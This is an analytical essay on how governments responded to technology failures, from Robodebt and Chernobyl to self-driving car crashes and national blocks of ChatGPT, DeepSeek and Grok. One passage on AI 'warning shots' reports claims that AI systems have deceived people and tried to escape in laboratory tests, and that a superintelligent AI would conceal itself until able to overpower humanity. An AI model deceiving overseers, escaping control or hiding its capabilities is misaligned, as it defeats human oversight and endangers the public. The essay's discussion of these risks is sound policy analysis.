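The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. An early official estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and later counts are higher. From 2013 the authority used a statistical model to score applications by risk, and officials investigated the high-scoring ones. The model counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. Under a strict reading of the law, a small error such as a missing signature could force a family to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The national ombudsman criticized the tax authority's conduct in 2017, a parliamentary inquiry condemned it in December 2020, and the government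 resigned in January 2021.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system divided their annual income of A$26,000 into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing, and billed them for benefits they had been entitled to. Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, and a royal commission reported in 2023.

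Neither case began with a single event that journalists could cover. Each family received its own letter, and many assumed the mistake was theirs. An accusation of fraud is also embarrassing, so people had a reason to keep quiet, much as Kuran and Sunstein would predict. The accuser also held most of the records that could have disproved the accusation.

But lack of publicity can't be the whole explanation. When the government itself operates the system, the body that would normally write new rules has a reason not to. Robodebt was a national news story by January 2017, yet it continued for almost three more years, until the government conceded a court case brought on behalf of one recipient. The ministers who could have stopped the scheme had counted on its savings. Richards and colleagues also found just one response among cases where a government agency had harmed the public using a known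 developer's system. It came from Detroit's police, after three wrongful arrests involving facial recognition and a successful lawsuit.

These cases are weak evidence about AI, but they show that underreaction can be very harmful. The Dutch repayment rule would have ruined families however officials selected them, and anyone who checked Robodebt's arithmetic could see the error. People who judge governments only by their responses to famous failures will miss such cases for years and may conclude that governments usually overreact.

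### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The nuclear industry offers a comparison between two sudden accidents that led to different kinds of action.

| | Three Mile Island, US, March 1979 | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, April 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Very little escaped | Fallout spread across much of Europe |
| Gap in the rules | Operator training and emergency planning at US plants | No binding duty to warn other countries |
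| Who could act | US regulators and the US nuclear industry | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the Soviet Union as a member |
| Main result | Domestic reforms but no treaty | Two treaties within five months |

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, equipment failures and operator errors melted part of a reactor's core. Nobody died in the accident, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days earlier. Regulators tightened their requirements, the industry founded an organization to inspect its own plants, and the US approved no new reactors until 2012.

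Three Mile Island contributed less to that long pause than people assume, because it sped up a decline that was already happening. Birkland, citing work by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, points out that support for nuclear power among federal policymakers had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident. The industry was willing to discuss the accident before Congress because it could argue that the plant's backup systems had worked.

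The Soviet government said nothing about the Chernobyl accident at first. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident only under pressure from Sweden. The harm had crossed borders, its source was undisputed, and the delay had shown foreign governments that they needed a rule requiring prompt notification. The IAEA had the necessary experts and lawyers, both Cold War blocs were members, and it had already published voluntary guidelines on notification and emergency assistance. In September 1986, governments adopted binding conventions on both subjects.

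These two accidents differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which condition mattered most. Fukushima helps a little, because it received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led internationally only to a nonbinding action plan. Severity alone is therefore not enough to produce a binding agreement. The notification treaties already existed by then, so a new treaty had less to fix.

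The 1986 treaties required governments to report accidents and made it easier to get help, but they didn't require safer reactors. Governments agreed quickly on the part of the problem that had angered their neighbors and was easy to solve. A fast international response to an AI accident might be similarly narrow.

### Will a warning shot bring action on AI?

Many people who work on AI governance expect policy to change after a "warning shot", an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. Severe risks from AI can sound like science fiction to a busy politician, but these people hope a serious incident would make the risks concrete and overcome the usual political obstacles, as Chernobyl did.

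*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), gives several reasons to doubt that a clear warning will come in time. Warnings may never be clear enough, because observers can dismiss them. AI systems have already deceived people and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and each time the result could be dismissed as artificial. Or the warning may come too late, since a system capable of overpowering humanity has no reason to reveal itself with a clumsy first attempt.

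People could also blame the wrong thing. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better pandemic defense systems. The site notes that the Covid-19 pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident was a possible origin. It also notes that the US responded to the September 11 attacks by invading Iraq, which had little to do with them.

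Some advocates of a halt to frontier AI development have turned this pessimism into criteria for a useful warning shot. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected, people must attribute it to AI, and it must produce a backlash against AI development rather than more enthusiasm for it. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped, and the public might want more medical AI afterwards. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but people half expect one, and the obvious reaction is to buy AI defenses. A striking military success with AI would probably attract investment.

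The last criterion is much harder to meet than the others. A government needs a public backlash against AI only for measures as drastic as a halt, not for requiring hospitals to secure their computers or developers to report accidents. Requiring the event to be unexpected is also debatable. Kingdon found that two aviation disasters close together reinforced each other, and Birkland argues that a second event can make an apparent fluke look like a trend, although repetition can also make people indifferent.

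Optimists reply that smaller events have already changed policy. ChatGPT's release in 2022 caused no large-scale harm, yet within about a year several governments had announced institutes to study AI safety and EU lawmakers had added rules for general-purpose models to their draft AI Act. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that governments began paying more attention to concrete AI risks partly because Claude Mythos could find software vulnerabilities, and that President Trump then signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face also led to bills and voluntary commitments. On this view, politicians will act before a disaster if they come to believe that AI could kill them too, just as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

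Optimists and pessimists are partly measuring different things. Optimists count any serious government action as a success, while pessimists count only measures strong enough to stop superintelligence. An executive order on cybersecurity meets the first standard but is close to irrelevant by the second. The pessimists' standard also assumes that a halt would be proportionate, but someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely would call it an enormous overcorrection.

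If Anyone Builds It concedes that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence, as some US officials used September 11 to pursue a war they already wanted, but only if people in government had prepared in advance. Kingdon's theory implies that milder rules also depend on such preparation. Much of the work of making a response proportionate therefore has to happen before the accident, when few people are paying attention and most of those drafting proposals already have strong views about AI.

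## Did the response to self-driving car crashes track the risk?

Self-driving cars are the AI product whose risks are easiest to measure. A few companies run easily identifiable fleets, and in California they need permits that officials can suspend. Companies file collision and mileage reports in California, and in June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued a national crash-reporting order. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company and the largest US operator, notes that the order covers minor damage that human drivers often don't report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to the police.

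Raw crash reports make driverless cars look worse than they are. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because it had no mileage data for the other companies.

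### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

KQED reported from the preliminary investigation that the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement that the software needed to predict her path. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber hadn't programmed the system to recognize and react to jaywalkers. With about 1.3 seconds left, the software determined that the car needed to brake hard. But Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to prevent erratic driving, and the system couldn't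 alert the operator, who had been looking at her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't make rules, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It primarily blamed the operator's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

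Uber halted its road tests in every city the day after the crash. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had attracted the industry with light rules, suspended Uber's testing in the state a week later. Two months later, Uber closed its Arizona operation and planned limited testing in Pittsburgh and two California cities, according to METRO Magazine. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Other governments mostly let other companies keep testing. Boston asked two local developers to pause briefly, and Toyota and Nvidia chose to pause their road tests. California went ahead with rules it had already approved, which from April 2 allowed it to issue permits for testing cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo kept driving in Arizona and opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix that December.

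### What one death could show

Uber's self-driving cars had driven roughly 3 million miles when Herzberg died. Uber had announced its two-millionth mile in December 2017 and was adding about a million every three months. One death in 3 million miles is equivalent to about 33 per 100 million, or 28 times the 2017 US rate of about 1.17 road deaths per 100 million miles.

**expected deaths at the human rate = 3 million × 1.17 ÷ 100 million = 0.035**

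**chance of at least one death = 1 − e^(−0.035) = 3.4%**

A fleet as safe as human drivers would therefore have been unlikely to kill anyone so soon. But the death is weaker evidence against Uber than it seems, because people would have made the same calculation for whichever company's car killed someone first. If all the test fleets together had driven 10 million miles, and each was as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one death would have been about 11%.

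The 95% confidence interval for Uber's rate runs from about 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, or from slightly safer than human drivers to about 160 times as deadly. An analyst might have started with a weak belief that the cars matched human drivers, giving it the same weight as an observed record of about one death in 85 million miles. Adding Uber's record would have changed that to two deaths in 88 million miles, which nearly doubles the estimated rate but leaves it very uncertain.

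The investigation was far more informative than the count. If a car can't brake for an emergency and its fleet's software doesn't account for people crossing mid-block, it will be dangerous the next time someone crosses there. Ducey's decision to suspend the test program is easy to defend, even though he had little more than a video and early police statements when he acted. The public lost almost nothing when testing stopped, and Arizona could have reversed the order.

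The wider response was too weak. In December 2019, the safety board recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA kept those assessments voluntary, and its crash-reporting order came more than three years after Herzberg's death. Reporting a crash costs a company very little, and earlier reports would have helped officials learn whether other fleets had similar faults.

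### San Francisco, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, moving about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

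Cruise met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV's order, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't disclose that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of this movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. On October 24 it indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

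Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown officials the complete video several times, but the highway patrol supported the DMV's account. Later, a law firm that Cruise had hired found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

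The suspension order gives two legal grounds, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, but doesn't indicate how much each one mattered. The DMV's response to an earlier accident offers a clue, because nobody accused Cruise of hiding anything in that case. In August 2023 a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation, and Cruise complied.

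The number of serious injuries wasn't alarming either. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles, mostly in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 0.39 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, so human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. The comparison is rough because Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the streets its own cars use. How the injury happened was more worrying, since any Cruise car might have moved off with a person trapped beneath it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update to fix this.

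The crash alone would probably have led to a recall and perhaps another cut to the fleet. The further step to a full suspension was likely mostly a response to the concealment, but that response was only partly punishment. The California DMV depends on what companies report, and a company that leaves out the worst part of one crash may have done the same with others. The DMV argued in its companion order on driverless testing that the omission itself put the public at risk by making the cars harder to evaluate. Officials had good reason to raise their estimate of the danger, even though the number of known injuries hadn't changed.

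Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the taxi business, stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. The DMV had ordered none of this and had told Cruise how to apply to get its permits back. The regulatory response was therefore much smaller than the commercial one, although the suspension clearly made the business harder to save.

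### Do crises in this industry pass?

Abraham and colleagues found that news counts poorly matched California's collision filings. They also describe a cycle of crisis and recovery. Their series of news-reported incidents entered a "rapid expansion" phase after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the Tempe crash in 2018, then returned to normal within six to 12 months. They attribute the recovery to regulators, lawsuits and the threat to companies' reputations.

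They then tested 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each, they compared average incident levels in the six months before and after. None of the 17 effects was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The directions of the effects were also close to random, as incidents rose after only three of the nine events they expected to increase them and fell after only three of the eight they expected to reduce them.

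This is poor evidence that the responses failed. The database contains so few self-driving incidents that only a huge effect would have stood out. The Tempe death and Uber's halt also happened in the same month, so monthly data can't separate them. When Cruise suspended operations, the news-based measure rose because coverage had surged, while Cruise's collisions in the state filings fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. That drop doesn't prove the streets became safer, because Cruise had stopped driving and its passengers presumably traveled some other way.

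The recovery pattern may be partly noise. Abraham and colleagues report that the monthly counts closely resemble a Poisson process, in which independent events produce clusters followed by quiet months even when regulators do nothing.

### How safe are driverless cars now?

The newest figures come from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Independent researchers at IIHS published a smaller comparison in July 2026, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles.

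| Source | Driverless miles | Injuries, against human drivers | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 81% fewer injury crashes | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | 92% fewer bodily-injury claims | 88% fewer property-damage claims |

Waymo has an interest in its own result, but it takes its crash data from mandatory federal reports and lists the crashes it used, so others can check the count. The 95% figure means Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The agreement with IIHS on injury crashes is reassuring.

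The result for any one city is less certain. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had few crashes to study. Waymo claims its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. Its cars had similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on whether the San Francisco benchmark is right.

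All of Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, which is where its most recent trouble occurred.

### Recalls and a freeway ban

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The recall was a software update, which Waymo said it had already finished installing on November 17. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* explains that NHTSA opened an inquiry on November 6, 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the installation. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, since Waymo's growing fleet had been driving for about a year after it, but it clearly didn't end the problem.

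Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. After cars drove into active work zones in May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 vehicles, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. It resumed freeway service later in the year, but on November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

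The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. At the end of the month, it issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. One concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signaled by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the filings list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries.

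Publicity may have sped up the ban, but the DMV had a better reason for it than a viral video. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said the cars kept entering work zones despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents, so officials had already tried a narrower measure. The ban leaves city streets open, and the DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. None of the eleven incidents involved a collision, but each put a car moving at speed where people might have been working on foot. The ban looks proportionate on the available evidence.

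California's new rules for driverless vehicles are also fairly narrow. They let police cite companies for traffic violations, require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and let local officials order cars out of an emergency zone, according to Sierra Daily News. Fire departments had complained for years about driverless cars getting in their way.

Some of the public reaction has had less to do with danger to people. After Waymo cars killed a dog and other animals, residents protested, and San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder asked state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars could operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. A local ban over animal deaths would be hard to justify on safety grounds if it sent passengers back to human drivers, though residents may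 have other reasons to object.

### Does caution cost lives?

Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If driverless cars are safer, each month of delay in their deployment leads to injuries they would have prevented.

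Waymo estimates that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days when its cars drive 4 million miles a week. At that rate, stopping the whole fleet for a month would allow about four such crashes, and waiting a year to double it would allow about 45. These figures are probably too high, because not every mile a Waymo drives replaces one that a person would have driven. The cars travel empty between passengers, and some riders would otherwise have walked or taken a train. Still, delay does allow some serious crashes, and regulators who ignore them will be too cautious.

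Past responses to publicized crashes probably caused little of this harm. Nobody had shown that Uber's test cars were safer than human drivers, and there is good reason to think they weren't. IIHS had no mileage data to calculate Cruise's crash rate. In both cases, officials stopped the company involved and let its competitors continue, and the fleet with the best safety record kept growing. A statewide ban on all driverless cars after the San Francisco crash would have done much more harm.

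One good reply from supporters of caution is that the industry needs public trust, and that a company that dismisses warnings could provoke a much broader ban after its first disaster. This is plausible but hard to test. Cruise's collapse didn't stop Waymo from expanding in the same city, so people seem able to tell companies apart, at least after a crash that killed nobody.

The other concerns situations that the cars have rarely or never faced. According to Quartz, analysts have pointed out that Waymo's data come only from urban roads it had mapped in advance. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. At the average US rate, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths, so Waymo's fatality rate could differ greatly from what its injury record suggests. Someone can accept all of Waymo's published figures for city streets and still support keeping its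 cars off freeways until they can reliably recognize a closed lane.

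## What happened when governments banned an AI product?

Partial restrictions are harder to impose on a chatbot than on a self-driving car service. California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways and leave them on city streets. With a chatbot, a government can block the website or app, but only the company can switch off a single feature or change what it does with people's data. Most governments that have blocked a chatbot were therefore bargaining with the company, and it makes sense to judge them partly by the concessions they won.

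### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details of a small share of subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stepped in after press reports of the leak, according to OpenAI's account in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). On March 30 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) recounts its other complaints, that ChatGPT got facts wrong and had no filter to check users' ages. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI complied by cutting off its Italian users itself. Anthropic later did much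 the same worldwide after the US order against Claude Fable 5.

The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set the terms for lifting the order. By April 30, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, let people object, and let them correct or erase false information about themselves. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and ask users their age. It had longer to submit a plan for proper age checks and to run an information campaign in the Italian media. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on April 28.

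None of these demands dealt with the bug. This looks like one of Kingdon's policy windows: the leak drew attention to ChatGPT, and the Garante used that attention to press objections it could have raised at any time since the product launched four months earlier. The demands may still have been good ones. OpenAI offered its new opt-out form to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so Italy's block improved the product elsewhere in Europe. But the age gate relied on whatever age a user typed in, and ThePrint reported that anyone objecting to the use of their data had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts showing that OpenAI had processed their data.

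The formal case achieved less. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. It did so because responsibility had passed to Ireland's regulator once that regulator recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Several other European authorities opened investigations in 2023, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

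### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

Italy's block began suddenly, which let economists measure its effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italian activity after the block with the change in the other two countries to cancel out anything that affected all three equally. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

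That figure covers only software releases (finished versions that others can download) by users who listed an employer or other organization. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, or about half. The margin of error runs from roughly a 10% fall to a 90% fall. Broader measures of these users' activity didn't change significantly, and nothing changed significantly among users who listed no organization.

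The economists have since replaced that paper. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant overall change in output. Italian users' chance of closing an "issue" (a bug report or other task attached to a project) on a given day did fall by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%. Less experienced users, whose accounts were opened in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Perhaps ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing them down, although Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

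*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal over the eight weeks before Italy blocked ChatGPT, the four weeks of the block and the four weeks after. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved changes and proposed changes. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Over 20 working days, a 6.4% loss is about 1.3 days of open-source work per developer.

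The loss is an average over all Italian developers in the data, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them used it, the users' activity must have fallen by about 19%. That is a large drop but not an implausible one, since Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. Their estimate covers a longer window, which makes it the better guide to the effect of the whole block but also gives other differences between the countries more time to affect the result.

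Many Italians tried to get around the block. Searches about VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the block's first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides where traffic comes from, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't observe VPN use itself, so the number of searchers who succeeded is unknown. Anyone who did succeed reduced both the economic cost of the block and the protection it gave their data.

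Nobody has measured the value of the privacy that Europeans gained, so we can't tell whether the ban's benefits outweighed its harms. It is easier to judge whether a narrower measure could have worked. In June 2024, Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and better ways to object, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. No user lost a service. However, Ireland had more leverage over Meta than Italy had over OpenAI, which had set up its Irish subsidiary only a week before the Italian order. The Garante, Italy's regulator, won modest improvements while doing fairly little harm, and a deadline backed by the threat of a block might have achieved them with even less.

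### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

Regulators restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese company's free chatbot, without a publicized injury to prompt them. In late January 2025 it topped Italy's download charts, days after news of its low cost made US technology stocks fall sharply, ANSA (2025) reported. Regulators based the restrictions on the company's privacy policy, because DeepSeek stores users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

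Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on January 28, 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR didn't apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. On January 30, the Garante ordered a "definitive" halt to its processing of Italian users' data. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations, including the storage of user data in China, a privacy policy available only in English, and the lack of a representative in the EU.

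Italy's block on DeepSeek barely worked. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the website and already installed apps kept running. Italian law obliges internet providers to cut off illegal betting and pirated football, but the Garante, the country's privacy regulator, could not make them block services that violate privacy. The order was still in force in March 2026.

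DeepSeek's app drew much the same complaint in South Korea. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that investigators there had also detected the app silently contacting servers of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. The privacy commission recommended a suspension, and DeepSeek agreed to halt new downloads from February 15, 2025. During the pause, the company added age checks and fixed several security weaknesses, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The commission then told the company to secure a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete prompts it had already transferred and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on April 28 after DeepSeek accepted some of these demands, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

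In Germany, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its app or comply with the rules on data transfers. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Google answered that it did not intend to remove the app, and it was still available in August, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

Bans on government devices had a different purpose, because they did not require DeepSeek to do anything. Australia's home affairs minister ordered its products off all government systems in February 2025 after an intelligence assessment that the risk was unacceptable, The Japan Times (2025) reported. The Czech government followed in July. These bans are much easier to justify than a national block. Officials handle information that a foreign intelligence service would want, they can use another chatbot, and the public loses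 nothing.

### Grok

In January 2026, governments learned that people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexually explicit images of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping prohibited content off their systems, and Malaysia relied on its communications law. The Philippines also blocked Grok soon afterwards.

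All three governments restored access within weeks, in return for promises. X gave Indonesia's ministry written guarantees that it would obey national law and strengthen its safeguards, according to *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026). Grok's developer, xAI, told the Philippines it would modify the product locally, with the "total exclusion of pornographic content", according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Malaysia's regulator said X had added safety measures but didn't specify them, so outsiders couldn't check whether Malaysia had gained anything (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

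Britain and the EU left Grok running while they investigated. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal inquiry into X on January 12, and the EU announced its own in late January. Grok meanwhile limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). That leaves fewer possible abusers and makes them easier to trace, but it doesn't remove the fault. In mid-January X also said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Because so many governments were pressing the company at once, nobody can say how much the Asian blocks contributed to these changes.

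The blocks still meet the test for a temporary halt because the abuse was continuing, victims couldn't take back images that strangers had copied, and the governments could restore access in a day. Blocking the whole chatbot because of its image tools was crude, but only X controlled those tools. A more serious limitation was that the blocks stopped only local users, so someone in another country could still have used Grok to undress an Indonesian woman in a photo.

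### Police facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, and Boston, Minneapolis and other cities followed. These local laws had no end date, and most did not restrict private companies or federal agents. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

The early bans came before the best-known failures. In a 2018 demonstration, the American Civil Liberties Union had run photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. The first widely known wrongful arrest was that of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after software matched his old driver's license photograph to blurry footage of a shoplifter. News outlets reported it that June, more than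 a year after San Francisco's vote. By early 2025 reporters had identified at least eight such arrests nationwide. Most police forces don't publish how many searches they run, so nobody can turn that count into an error rate.

Some governments relaxed their restrictions when crime rose. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia required the legislature's approval for any local police use in 2021, then replaced that requirement a year later with rules that included a minimum accuracy standard. Politico obtained records from the first year after New Orleans changed its policy. Police had completed 15 searches, nine of which found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. The sample is too small to tell much about accuracy, but it suggests that police would have solved few additional cases without the earlier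 ban.

Some evidence favors police use of facial recognition. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, studied 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and linked adoption of the technology to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. They did not measure the effects of banning it, and cities that buy such systems may also be changing their policing in other ways.

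Police also got around restrictions on facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies to run facial recognition searches for them at least five times. It reported in 2025 that New Orleans officers had received live facial recognition alerts from a private camera network for two years. The city's law did not permit this, even after it was loosened.

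Detroit restricted facial recognition but never banned it. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo lineup held directly after one. This rule is narrower than a ban and targets the mistake in his case, where an officer treated a computer's suggestion as evidence. It would not address accurate tracking by police, which worried many supporters of the city bans.

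### Short bans and open-ended ones

| Restriction | How long it lasted | What would end it | What the government got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Four weeks | Seven listed changes | Privacy notice, opt-out, age gate |
| South Korea, DeepSeek downloads | 72 days | Compliance with Korean privacy law | Age checks, Korean privacy policy, partial compliance on data |
| Indonesia, Grok | 22 days | Better safeguards | Written guarantees |
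| Malaysia, Grok | Nearly two weeks | Better safeguards | Measures it did not describe |
| Italy, DeepSeek | In force after 13 months | No stated terms | The app's removal from Italian stores, which came before the order |

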